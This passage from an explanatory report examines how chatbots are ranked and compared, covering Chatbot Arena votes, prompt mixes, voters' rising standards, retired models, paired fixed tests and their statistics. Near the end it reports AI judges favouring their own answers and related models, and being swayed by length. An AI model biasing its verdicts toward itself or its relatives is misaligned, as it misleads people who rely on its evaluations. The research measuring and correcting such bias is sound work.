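The researchers also built a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength. It sent many maths prompts to OpenAI's o1 and many creative ones to a Gemini model. In January 2025 they entered four versions on the live site, and all four beat the best single model available to them. The top version scored 1389, against 1364 for that model. The 25-point lead is probably somewhat too high, because picking the highest of four scores favours a lucky one, and a larger version that should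 have been better scored lower. The largest version also beat every model it could route to on LiveBench, a fixed test with checkable answers, so the method had learned more than which style voters like.

The quality of the predictions still depends on the votes. The method can't rank a new model until visitors have voted on it and someone has retrained the predictor. It has little data on prompts unlike those on Arena, such as questions about a 300-page contract. Nobody can directly check the ranking for a single prompt, because no prompt gets thousands of votes. A buyer should use the predictions to draw up a shortlist and then test the models on it.

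### When many prompts test the same skill

A skewed mix of prompts can also affect which models developers build. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated this with imaginary models and prompts. Each model had its own level in each of several skills, and each prompt called on some skills more than others. At every step, the simulation added whichever new model would score highest.

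If 70% of prompts call on coding and 30% on writing, the same improvement raises the average result more than twice as much in coding as in writing. The simulated models therefore specialised more and more in the skills that were already common among the prompts. Adding the new prompts that best separated the existing models made this worse, because the models differed most in the skills that developers had been working on. Selecting hard prompts by how well they separate models, as was done for the fixed test Arena-Hard, risks the same effect.

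Liu and colleagues propose calculating ratings from a three-player game. One player picks a prompt, the second picks a model and the third picks a rival model. The prompt player gains when the prompt separates the two models, while the other two each want their own model to win. The ratings come from an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player could do better by changing only their own. Adding 100 copies of a prompt only gives the prompt player more ways to make the same choice, so it doesn't change the ratings.

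They tried this on 500 Arena-Hard prompts with 17 models, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first, possibly because it rated its own answers too highly. They then added copies of prompts it did badly on. After 250 copies it had dropped well down the ordinary Elo ranking, but it was still first in the equilibrium ranking after 500.

Arena couldn't easily adopt the method, because it requires results for every pair of models on every prompt, and an Arena prompt usually gets one battle between two models. Getting those results for these 17 models took over half a million AI verdicts. The ratings also depend mostly on a small set of prompts that separate the strongest models, and those prompts may be very different from a real workload.

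Liu and colleagues acknowledge a more basic objection when they compare their approach with voting theory. In an election, a thousand people who want the same thing should count for more than one person. Similarly, if 30% of Arena's visitors ask about programming, ignoring the repetition means ignoring how many people want help with it. The equilibrium method suits someone who wants a model with no weak spots, but counting every prompt is better for finding the model that will satisfy the most users.

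### Letting readers choose the mix

Jung and colleagues let readers decide how to weight the prompts. They built a web page where people can select categories from the 2025 Arena data, give some of them double weight and see how the ranking changes. Clicking on a result shows the prompts behind it.

Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI models tried it in 45-minute sessions. They often found that a broad category contained prompts irrelevant to their work, and removed the narrower groups that didn't fit. One participant, who was choosing a model for maths teaching, kept only school and early university topics. Another had always considered Claude Opus the best model, but found Gemini ahead in the categories that mattered to them. The study didn't test whether people ended up choosing better models.

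Users can easily request more detail from the page than the votes can support. In the 400 narrow groups, each model has an average of about 13 battles per group, with a margin of error of roughly ±190 points. In the 53 broader categories, the average is nearly 100 battles and the margin is about ±70 points. One participant saw that the model Kimi had a 100% win rate in a maths education group, but ignored the result because it was based on so few votes.

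Someone who favours a particular supplier can also keep adjusting the weights until that supplier's model comes first, then present the result as the company's own ranking. Writing down the weights before looking at any results prevents this.

### Why difficulty is so hard to measure

All these remedies need a way to identify hard prompts, and every measure of difficulty depends on the models. Difficulty labels come from a single AI model. Calling a prompt hard if it separates strong models from weak ones is circular, because the ranking determines which models count as strong. This method also misses the hardest prompts, because strong models fail them too.

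The table shows why. It assumes that voters pick the correct answer when only one is correct and otherwise split evenly.

| Prompt | Strong model is right | Weak model is right | Strong model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 97% | 51% |
| Demanding | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Nearly impossible | 3% | 1% | 51% |

Judged by the last column alone, a nearly impossible problem looks the same as an easy one. "Both are bad" votes can tell them apart. Frick and colleagues use these votes by adding an imaginary bad model with a strength of zero to the formula:

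$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_A} + e^{\xi_B}}$$

If two chatbots both have a strength of zero on a prompt, a third of voters can be expected to vote "both are bad", compared with only 6% if both have a strength of 2. Low strengths for every chatbot therefore suggest that the prompt is hard. But voters' standards rise over time, and a wrong answer that looks right won't get a "both are bad" vote.

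Voters also sometimes fail to recognise the correct answer. In the maths battles where exactly one answer was correct, they chose it only 74% of the time, and the mistakes that Jung and colleagues inspected often involved complex formulas or precise calculations. If the other 26% all chose the wrong answer, the strong model's win rate on the demanding prompt in the table would fall from 70% to 60%, and its lead from 147 points to 68. If voters recognised the correct answer only 60% of the time, the lead would be 28 points. Beyond a certain difficulty, harder prompts could therefore narrow the gaps between models in a ranking, as easy prompts do.

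Arena's expert prompts don't seem to have reached that level, since they spread the models out more than ordinary prompts do. People who can write these prompts can presumably judge the answers better than most. But a wide spread could also come from voters who consistently prefer the more impressive-looking answer, so having specialists check some of these votes would be worthwhile.

The time a skilled person would need for a task measures its difficulty independently of the models. This works quite well for professional work, but different things are hard for people and for models. For example, anyone can count the letters in "strawberry" in a few seconds, but some models have failed at it.

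### Handling difficulty in a small arena

In an office arena, the person who writes the prompt can rate its difficulty before seeing the answers, for example by estimating how long the task would take a competent colleague. That person is best placed to judge, and because the rating comes first, it can't depend on which model did well.

The organiser can also collect a larger share of votes on hard prompts than real use would produce. Suppose a fifth of real prompts are hard and the budget allows 150 decisive votes per pair. Sampling prompts in that proportion gives 30 votes on hard prompts, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Making half of the prompts hard gives 75 votes and a margin of about 11 points. The organiser can then weight the votes to match the real mix, which makes the overall result about as precise as one from 110 unweighted votes.

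Results for hard and routine prompts are usually worth reporting separately, because the best decision may be to buy two models. If a cheap model does as well as an expensive one on routine prompts, the expensive one is needed only for the hard ones. Frick and colleagues tested their router, which chose among seven models, under a series of limits on the average cost per prompt. It generally scored higher than any single model at a similar price.

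## Comparing models from different periods

Arena's text ranking puts models from 2023 and 2026 on one scale, but the difference between their scores may not reflect three years of progress alone. Visitors never compared most of these models directly, and the site changed a lot in the meantime. The models, the prompts, the voters and the opponents each model is paired with can all affect a score.

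Suppose an office arena puts model A 40 points ahead of model B in January but only 10 points ahead in July. Any of the four could be the cause:

| What changed | How it could shrink A's lead | How to hold it still |
|---|---|---|
| The models | B's developer improved it without changing its name | Test frozen versions |
| The prompts | Staff now ask more questions that both models answer well | Repeat some of the old prompts |
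| The voters | New staff have joined, or the old ones now want something different | Show people saved answers from January |
| The opponents | A new model has arrived that B often beats and A doesn't | Look only at battles between A and B |

### Models that change behind their names

A model is frozen if its version can't change, as with a dated release or a published set of weights. LMSYS began listing GPT-4 by dated versions in December 2023 so that each name would refer to a fixed model. Chen and colleagues classed 106 of the 129 models in their log, which runs to August 2024, as frozen. The other 23 names could refer to a model that changed, including Vicuna, which LMSYS itself upgraded.

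A model with frozen weights can still answer differently if its host changes the system prompt or the length limit. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in 40 frozen models and found that answer length was stable in only eight. Answers from Llama-3-70B grew by 5.9% a month, while those from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 grew by only 0.1%. Longer answers don't prove that the hosting changed, because users may have started writing prompts that call for longer answers.

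Arena sometimes handles a change by restarting a score. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in four rankings, using only votes from 1 July onwards. It has also listed an image model under separate names when different companies hosted it, which would be sensible for text models too.

### How old and new scores connect

Alpaca left the battles in August 2023, so visitors in 2026 can't vote on it. Its score is connected to those of today's models only through a chain of shared opponents. Alpaca was on the site at the same time as the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was still there in August 2024. That version overlapped with Claude 3 Opus, which arrived in March 2024 and still appeared in 3 of the 175 battles that Singh and colleagues sampled on 17 January 2025. Later models continue the chain to 2026.

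Each comparison between models reflects the prompts used at the time. The table below compares a bridge model with an older model in 2024 and with a newer one in 2026. The 2026 prompts are harder, so they produce larger gaps between all three models.

| Gap in points | On 2024 prompts | On 2026 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge over older model | 50 | 80 |
| Newer model over bridge | 70 | 100 |
| Newer model over older model | 120 | 180 |

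Visitors measure the first gap in 2024, at 50 points, and the second in 2026, at 100. The ranking adds them and puts the newer model 150 points ahead, which is wrong for the prompts of either year. More votes would only narrow the margin of error around 150. Arena connects 2024 to 2026 through many parallel chains of comparisons, which reduces random error, but the same change in prompts affects all of them.

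In one of Arena's rankings, Mixtral 8x7B, a model from December 2023, has a score of exactly 1114 with a margin of ±0.0, so Arena evidently measures the other scores from it. Fixing Mixtral's score prevents all the scores from rising or falling together, but it doesn't make scores from different periods fully comparable, because the prompts and voters can still change. Mixtral was also not among the models that Singh and colleagues encountered in early 2025.

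The chain of comparisons linking two groups of models can also break completely, and then the votes can't be used to measure the gap between the groups. Singh and colleagues tested this with seven imaginary models and 2,000 simulated battles. The ranking matched the models' true strengths when every model could meet every other. After the researchers restricted the pairings so that the models no longer formed one network, the scoring code still produced a ranking, but it put four of the seven models in the wrong places.

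Arena's main text ranking is unlikely to split into groups of models with no votes connecting them, since dozens of models overlap in any month. Sparse connections are more likely, especially in a narrow category where two generations of models share only a few hundred votes. If an office arena replaces all its models at once, no votes connect the old models to the new ones.

### Prompts in more languages

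Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena's prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian went from 1% to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese ranking, and then fell to 6.2% by January 2025.

The public logs behind these figures end in August 2024, so the later figures come only from battles involving Cohere's own models. That probably makes little difference, because the site chooses models without regard to the prompt, but it limits each month's sample to a few thousand battles.

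A change of this size can move a score noticeably. A model that wins 70% of its battles in Russian and 50% of all others would win 50.2% overall when 1% of prompts are in Russian, and 53.1% when 15.7% are. That increase is worth about 20 points, although the model is the same. If Arena had retired the model in 2023, it would not have gained those points.

Singh and colleagues report that coding, maths and longer conversations also became more common. For a model strong in those areas, the date it stopped receiving votes may affect its rating as much as a small improvement in quality.

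### Models that quietly stopped appearing

Of the 243 public models that Singh and colleagues tracked, 205 averaged ten battles or fewer from 3 March to 23 April 2025. The site's public code listed only 47 as retired. The researchers call the 205 "silently deprecated", meaning the site had almost stopped showing them without telling the developers.

The site may not have decided on each of these retirements individually. It has a limited number of votes a day and gives more of them to new and leading models. Every private variant also uses some, which leaves fewer for other models. Open models were somewhat more likely to be retired, at 88–89% compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

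Arena now promises to publicly list every model it retires from battles. It may retire a model if the model is no longer accessible, if the same series has a newer version, or if several developers offer better models at lower prices. These are reasonable ways to save votes, but a model that meets all three conditions can still be the best link for comparing models from two periods.

Singh and colleagues suggest retiring the weakest 30% of models in each licence group. That would be fairer to open models, but it would have kept about 170 of the 243 models in rotation, leaving very few votes for each. A dozen long-lived models, chosen to cover a range of strengths, would connect the periods with far fewer votes.

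### How one retirement changes the order

Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two tasks to show the effect that retiring a model can have. The simulation had two phases of 1,000 battles each. Most prompts in the first phase came from task 1, and the second phase shifted towards task 2. In one version all four models stayed throughout, and in the other, model D left after the first phase.

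The table gives the win rates they assigned to each pair, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Pair | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 60% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% |
| B against C | 70% | 60% |
| B against D | 90% | 20% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% |

Model D is the weakest on task 1 but easily beats B and C on task 2. When D left halfway through, A and D ranked lower than when all four models stayed, and B and C ranked higher.

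A simpler version makes the cause easier to see. Suppose every pair counts equally, the first phase is all task 1 and the second all task 2, and pairs that stay meet equally often in both. The average win rates are then:

| Model | All four stay | D leaves halfway |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5% (1st) | 54.2% (2nd) |
| B | 55.8% (2nd) | 67.5% (1st) |
| C | 41.7% (4th) | 51.7% (3rd) |
| D | 45.0% (3rd) | 26.7% (4th) |

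B gains the most because all its battles against D were on the task B was good at. It keeps a 90% win rate over D, which would now beat it four times out of five. Weighting doesn't help, since this calculation already gives every pair equal weight and there are no battles between B and D on other tasks to weight.

Singh and colleagues treat the order with all four models as the true one, which it is for someone who does both tasks equally often. On task 2 alone, the task visitors ask for by the end, the order would be A, D, B, C, with the retired model, D, in second place. Even without retirements, a ranking that pools years of votes reflects an average of past prompts rather than current ones.

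The simulation shows that retiring models can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens. B goes from leading D by 382 points to trailing it by 241, and few real pairs can change that much. A real ranking is more likely to change by a few places among models with similar scores. To find out how much, Arena could bring a few retired models back for a month and compare their new results with their old scores, as LMSYS once did with the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

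### Voters who expect more

People often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes its developer did change it, but people may also have come to expect more. Chen and colleagues could separate the two explanations because Arena's visitors judged many of the same unchanged models for months without seeing their names.

They distinguish two kinds of verdict. Choosing the better of two answers is a relative verdict. "Both are bad" is an absolute one, because the voter has to compare the answers with a standard of their own. If *q* is how good each answer seems and *r* is the lowest quality the voter will accept, the voter rejects both when:

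$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

The share of these votes can rise because *r* goes up, because *q* goes down as voters notice more faults, or because the answers really are worse for the prompts people now write. Chen and colleagues count the first two as voters becoming pickier.

To estimate the change, they compared each pair of models only with itself:

$$\text{both bad} = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months} + \text{error}$$

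Here α is the pair's own starting level, so it doesn't matter that some pairs are much better than others. The slope β is how much the share rises each month while the two models stay the same.

Across 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 frozen pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (±0.35). The share of ties hardly changed, so the increase came almost entirely from votes that would earlier have picked a winner.

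At that rate the share would rise by about 21 points in a year, the figure Chen and colleagues quote. That is probably too high for the whole period. By their month-by-month estimates, the share was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, a rise of about 1.2 points a month. The steeper slope mainly reflects 2024, when visitors cast 92% of these votes.

The rise in "both are bad" votes also appears without the regression. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. But few pairs lasted this long. Half the votes were on pairs that were compared for about two months or less, so the trend over the full 15 months is pieced together from short, overlapping comparisons.

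### Ruling out prompts, hosting and the website

Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation in many ways to see whether something other than the voters could explain the rise. The table gives the most informative results.

| Votes or adjustment | Rise in points per month |
|---|---|
| All frozen pairs, no adjustment | 1.71 ±0.35 |
| Adjusted for language, code, maths and difficulty labels | 1.63 ±0.29 |
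| Also adjusted for prompt length and number of turns | 1.57 ±0.29 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-ups | 1.30 ±0.33 |
| Very common prompts only | 1.61 ±1.88 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 ±0.39 |
| Models with published weights only | 2.12 ±0.57 |
| Models with stable answer length only | 1.16 ±0.31 |
| Within periods between changes to the battle page | 1.03 ±0.61 |
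| Without the last week of the log | 1.56 ±0.33 |

A change in the prompts is the hardest explanation to rule out. The log records each prompt's language and AI-assigned labels such as "complex", but not its text, so Chen and colleagues couldn't hold the prompts fixed or compare verdicts on the same prompt a year apart. An "easy" prompt from 2024 may still be harder than an "easy" one from 2023. The very common prompts come closest to a fixed set, but there are too few of them to show a rise reliably.

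They also estimated that the unrecorded features of a prompt would have to be 36 times as important as the recorded ones to account for the whole trend. This estimate assumes that all features together explain only slightly more about a vote than the recorded ones do. If all features together explain five times as much, the figure drops to 2.7. Harder prompts could therefore be responsible for part of the rise, though probably not for all of it.

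Hosting looks less important. The trend is smaller among models whose answers stayed the same length, but still clearly positive. To check the effect of the website, the researchers used the public history of the battle page's code, which changed 56 times. The share of "both are bad" votes moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points at the 11 biggest changes, and by just as much at 36 dates without a big change.

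On 7 August 2024, daily traffic rose from about 5,800 battles to 7,500, and the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by nearly nine points. A new ChatGPT model arrived at the same time, but the changes remain unexplained. Leaving out that week lowers the trend only a little.

### The same people grew stricter

The average vote would become harsher if later visitors were more sceptical than early ones, even if nobody changed their mind. Chen and colleagues checked for this by following 24,508 voters (counted by network address) who returned over at least a month. Within the same voter, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair again more than a month later, the share rose by 2.30 points (±1.3).

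Voters who joined later also started out stricter. Among voters' first recorded votes, the share rose by 1.25 points for each month later that the voter joined. These voters can't have learned to be strict by voting on Arena. Most had presumably used other chatbots, and better ones became available each month, but the log doesn't record what anyone used elsewhere.

Voters' standards seem to rise slowly as people get used to better chatbots, rather than after a single strong answer. Voters were no more likely to reject both answers in a battle when their previous battle had included a stronger model.

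Across the site as a whole, voters' standards rose about as fast as the models improved. The average rating of the models in battles rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, but the share of battles in which voters rejected both answers went from 19.4% to 20.6%. That share alone would suggest that chatbots hadn't improved.

Chen and colleagues calculate that a model from the August 2024 battles would score 78% against one from May 2023. The usual formula gives 80% for the average gap of 245 points. Their figure is lower because it averages the win rates for every combination of models, and the win rate rises more slowly as the gap widens. For example, gaps of 45 and 445 points also average 245, but they give win rates of 56% and 93%, which average only 75%.

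### Relative verdicts held up better

Among decisive votes on frozen pairs at least 20 points apart, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the time. That share held steady over seven and a half months in 2024, with an estimated trend of 0.00 percentage points a month and a total change of probably no more than two percentage points either way. "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points over the same months, so voters were rejecting more answers even though their preferences between models stayed about the same.

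This makes sense, because someone with two answers on the screen doesn't need to remember what they thought was good enough last year. But the share is an average over many pairs, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

The 2023 results are less reassuring. In the first months the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 percentage points below its May 2023 level, and from December onwards it stayed four to six percentage points below. A fall from 70% to 65% would shrink a gap of 147 rating points to 108. This could be partly luck, because there were few votes in 2023 and they covered a small set of early models. It could also mean that voters found it harder to tell the models apart as their questions changed. Either way, the links between the first models and those of 2024 are weaker than the later links.

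A model's score can also change when it keeps winning the same share of decisive votes. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, like a tie. Suppose the stronger model always wins two-thirds of decisive votes, and the decisive share falls from 70% of votes to 56%, roughly the drop seen in 2024. Its overall result falls from 61.7% to 59.3%, and its lead shrinks from 83 points to 66. The lead shrinks because voters have become pickier, even though neither model has changed. A ranking that leaves out ties and "both are bad" votes avoids this.

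### Using frozen models to remove the drift

Since voters became stricter with all models at about the same rate, some models can be used as a baseline for judging others. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Seventeen of them seemed to be getting significantly worse when assessed individually.

For each model, the researchers used the frozen pairs that did not include it to estimate how much the share of "both are bad" votes changed each month. They subtracted that change from the model's own results, which reduced the average drift from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

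The correction comes from other models' pairs because including a model's own votes would subtract part of any real decline in that model along with the drift.

Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes for an office's staff chatbot rises from 15% in January to 22% in June, while the share for a pair of frozen reference models rises from 18% to 24%. Stricter staff or harder questions probably account for six of the chatbot's seven points, and the remaining point might be a real decline. But with 200 votes for each percentage, the margin of error on that point is ±11 percentage points. A small arena can therefore use this method to check complaints of a large decline, but not to track small changes.

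The correction removes whatever affects all the models equally. It can't show whether voters or prompts caused the drift, and it doesn't remove changes that affect only some models. If staff begin writing in Polish and the chatbot is the only model that writes it badly, its corrected result will rightly still get worse.

Saved answers allow a stricter comparison. If staff judge the same 20 prompts each quarter, with the same pair of answers to each, any change in the votes must come from the judges. But the prompts aren't the judges' own questions, so they may judge the answers less carefully, and anyone who remembers an answer isn't judging it afresh. Using both frozen models on live prompts and saved answers on fixed prompts gives a better idea of where a change comes from.

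### Rescaling in Arena's records

Arena's changelog from July 2025 to late October 2026 lists no rescaling of the text scores to correct for time, but it does list changes that could affect them. On 14 July 2025 the site tightened its removal of repeated prompts, which now filters out about 10% of votes. Nine days later it began giving less weight to pairs of models that had met often, partly because retired models can't collect new votes. In August 2025, without changing the scores, it added battles with unlisted models to the vote totals it displays, so a jump in a model's vote count that month doesn't mean that more people voted.

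Arena's agent ranking, which doesn't use pairwise votes, used to score each model relative to the average. If stronger newcomers raised the average by four points, a model's score would drop from plus six to plus two even though its performance hadn't changed. Arena recently anchored these scores to a set of established models, so a higher average no longer lowers them, according to an 18 November entry reproduced in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026).

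This approach follows the same principle as the frozen reference models, but it works only while the established models keep running, and Arena will eventually have to replace them. The ranking's original method, as Arena described it in June, also gave more weight to recent sessions. That keeps a ranking up to date but makes it less suitable for comparing models from different years.

Judging can become stricter even when the judges are AI models. On 17 November Arena changed how it detects misbehaviour for its Alignment Index. Several AI judges now read each sampled session in full, and a majority must agree before it counts as a failure. Measured failure rates rose for most models, but their order stayed much the same. Someone comparing October's rates with late November's could easily mistake the stricter judging for a decline in the agents' trustworthiness.

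### Running an arena for more than one season

An organisation that wants to compare this year's chatbots with next year's has to plan the comparison from the start, because it cannot collect the missing votes afterwards.

- Keep two or three frozen models in rotation, including at least one that you don't expect to buy. Models with downloadable weights are safest, since no supplier can withdraw them.
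- Before retiring a reference model, run it alongside its replacement. With 150 decisive votes between them, the link has a margin of about ±56 points, and every further replacement adds to the error.
- Make sure the reference models get battles on every kind of prompt that matters to you. A link made only of coding questions says little about letters to customers.
- Estimate each month's drift from pairs that don't include the model you are checking.
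- Repeat a small set of fixed prompts with saved answers, and keep them away from suppliers.
- Ask which answer is better and, separately, whether each answer is good enough to use. The four usual buttons combine the two questions.
- Report the two results separately. Use the preferences to compare models, and give the share of acceptable answers both as voters gave it and corrected for drift. If staff now need more from a chatbot, the uncorrected figure is the one that shows whether they are getting it.
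- Write down the date of every change to the models, the page, the filters and the group of voters.
- To compare two models from different years, recalculate both scores from all the votes in one go. Don't subtract a score in an old report from one in a new report.

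## Adding fixed tests that probe chosen abilities

In a fixed test, every model answers the same prompts, the answers are marked by the same rule, and the organiser can repeat the test as often as they like. Changes in prompts, voters and opponents can move an arena score, but they can't affect a fixed test. If a chatbot scores 81% in March and 74% in June, and the drop is too large to be luck, the chatbot has probably changed.

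This works only if the rest of the setup also stays the same, including the model's instructions, its access to tools and the marking. If an AI model marks the answers, scores from before and after a switch to a newer version of it may not be comparable, just as they may not be if all the voters in an arena were replaced.

The organiser also decides what the test covers. It can include things that arena visitors rarely ask about, such as 300-page contracts, and things they can't judge, such as whether a refund was calculated correctly.

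### Why identical prompts need fewer trials

Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* why a ten-point difference between two students' scores means more when both take the same exam. If one student gets 50% on this year's exam and another gets 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
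|---|---|---|
| A right | 350 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

Models A and B answer the same 500 questions, and A scores 80% to B's 76%. They do equally well on 420 of the questions, so the comparison depends on the other 80, where A does better on 50 and B on 30. The margin of error on the four-point gap is ±3.5 points, so A is probably better. If each model had answered a different set of 500 questions, the margin would be ±5.1 points and the gap could easily be luck.

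In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the general formula for the standard error of a gap, which is about half the margin:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions, which is 0.54 in this example. The more the models tend to miss the same questions, the smaller the error.

Arena battles are also paired, since both models answer the same prompt. But voters often pick a winner when the answers are equally correct, and those votes add noise. If voters choose the correct answer whenever only one is correct and otherwise split evenly, A wins just 52% of the votes. The table shows how many trials are needed to shrink the margin of error to the size of the gap.

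| Method | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Same questions for both models | 380 questions |
| Different questions for each model | 820 questions per model |
| Blind votes | 2,400 decisive votes |

As with votes, these numbers are too low for planning, because detecting the gap 80% of the time takes about twice as many questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does this calculation.

The organiser can also reuse the saved answers. If a third model answers the same 380 questions, the organiser can compare it with both others, whereas an arena would need new votes for each pair.

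### What repeated runs add

Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so part of the error comes from luck in the answers and part from luck in which questions the organiser chose. Averaging several runs reduces only the first part. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{questions}} + V_{\text{answers}}/K}{n}}$$

The two *V*s are the variances from the choice of questions and from the answers. Running the same 50 questions a thousand times would show almost exactly how a model does on those 50, but leave a lot of doubt about how it would do on a different 50.

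Averaging over repeated answers helps a lot, because Wang found that random variation in the answers is usually the larger source of noise in a paired comparison. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, two models with scores around 50% must differ by 11 points to be clearly different in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to eight points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between two and four.

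An organiser who runs 200 questions four times should average each question's results and calculate the error from the 200 averages, rather than treat the runs as 800 questions. Questions that share a text raise the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Mistakes like these are common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Messing which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small.

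Miller advises against lowering a chatbot's temperature (the setting for how much its answers vary) to get steady results, because this can change the average score and may even increase the variation between questions. The test should use the settings the organisation will use in practice.

Comparing many models also makes chance differences more likely. Six models make 15 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold there is a good chance that at least two models will appear to differ when they don't. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

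### Tests with answer keys

Tests with an answer key are cheap to mark, but writing good questions is expensive. GPQA, a set of 500 hard multiple-choice science questions written by experts, cost more than $120,000.

The answer key can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that solves such a question correctly is marked wrong, and a model that gets full marks probably had access to the answer key.

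Results on tests with answer keys are often close to Arena's ranking. *LiveBench* (2024), which describes a test designed to limit contamination, reports a correlation of 0.91 between its scores and Arena's. This agreement is useful evidence for both, since LiveBench uses no human preferences. But strong models tend to be good at most things, so tests of quite different abilities can still correlate highly.

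### How Arena-Hard turns votes into a fixed test

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), Li, Chiang and colleagues describe Arena-Hard, a fixed test made of open-ended prompts. They started with 200,000 Arena prompts and removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English prompts. They sorted the rest into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4-Turbo check each prompt against the seven criteria that Arena uses for its hard-prompt labels. They kept only prompts that met at least six criteria and came from topics with a high average score. The final test has two prompts from each of 250 topics.

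An AI judge compares a model's answer to each prompt with the answer of a baseline model, originally GPT-4 from March 2023. The judge writes its own solution first, then chooses one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It judges every pair twice, swapping the answers' positions the second time, in case it favours whichever comes first. Evaluating a model therefore takes 1,000 verdicts and costs about $20.

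The choice of prompts matters a lot. When Li and colleagues replaced the 500 prompts with random ones from Arena, the correlation with Arena's ranking fell from 95% to 65% in one sample and 73% in another.

A baseline goes out of date as models improve, since a test can't separate two models that both beat the baseline nearly every time. According to *JudgeArena* (2026), version 2.0 of Arena-Hard has 750 prompts, some of them for creative writing, and uses o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash as baselines. Both models date from early 2025.

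### What a 98.6% correlation can hide

Developers often quote Arena-Hard's 98.6% correlation with Arena. That figure comes from a comparison of 20 models from 2023 and 2024, using only Arena's hard English prompts, with style control applied to both rankings. The correlation with Arena's ordinary English ranking, without style control, was 93.2%.

Even 98.6% leaves room for mistakes among close rivals. The figure is a rank correlation, which depends on how many places each model moves:

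$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings and *n* is the number of models. Suppose nine pairs of neighbours swap places, first with second, third with fourth, and so on. Each swap adds 2 to the sum, and the correlation is still 98.6%. Despite that high correlation, a buyer using the test to choose between the top two models would pick the wrong one.

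The actual result was better than that. A second measure that Li and colleagues report implies that six of the 190 model pairs were in a different order. But the 20 models ranged from GPT-4-Turbo down to Vicuna-33B, and most pairs in that range are easy to order.

A test can correlate highly with Arena and still fail to separate most pairs of models. The older MT-Bench had a correlation of 89.9%, but only 22.6% of model pairs had score intervals that didn't overlap, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard. For choosing a test to separate similar models, this share is more useful than the correlation.

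The correlation can't show that either ranking measures quality, because human voters and AI judges may make the same mistakes. If both favor long answers, their rankings will agree for that reason.

### How AI judges go wrong

Li and colleagues tested the effect of length by telling Llama 3.1 70B to explain everything in as much detail as possible. This raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the model scored slightly lower with the instruction than without it, 39.8 against 41.7.

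AI judges also favour their own answers. On 30 September 2026, Arena reported that they choose their own responses 70% more often than humans choose them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that such a preference may be partly deserved, because stronger models write better answers. But that can't fully explain the gap Arena found between AI judges and humans unless humans systematically undervalue those answers.

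Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges also favour "student" models related to them, and that this bias is harder to detect than others. It could affect a company that tunes a small model on a large model's answers and then uses the large model to mark the small one.

Some errors by AI judges come from a lack of ability. The LiveBench paper reports early evidence that models which struggle with a hard maths or logic problem also struggle to tell whether someone else's answer to it is right. AI judges can also miss unsafe answers, according to Google's guidance, which Lagonsin (2026) summarises in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

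Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Every real gap between models then shrinks by a quarter, so a four-point lead looks like three. The effect is worse if the judge accepts 40% of the wrong answers from a model it is related to. If that model and an unrelated one are both right 80% of the time, the related model scores 84% and the other scores 80%.

Using several judges helps reduce bias. With GPT-4-Turbo alone, OpenAI's models ranked 0.6 places higher on average than in Arena voters' rankings, and Anthropic's ranked 0.8 places lower. Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reversed both differences and reduced them to 0.4 places on average. An organisation should preferably choose a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison, and have people mark at least 50 answers from each model without seeing the judge's verdict. It should also compare the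 judge's mistakes across models, because a judge that is 90% accurate overall can still be biased towards one of them.

### Asking the same easy thing again

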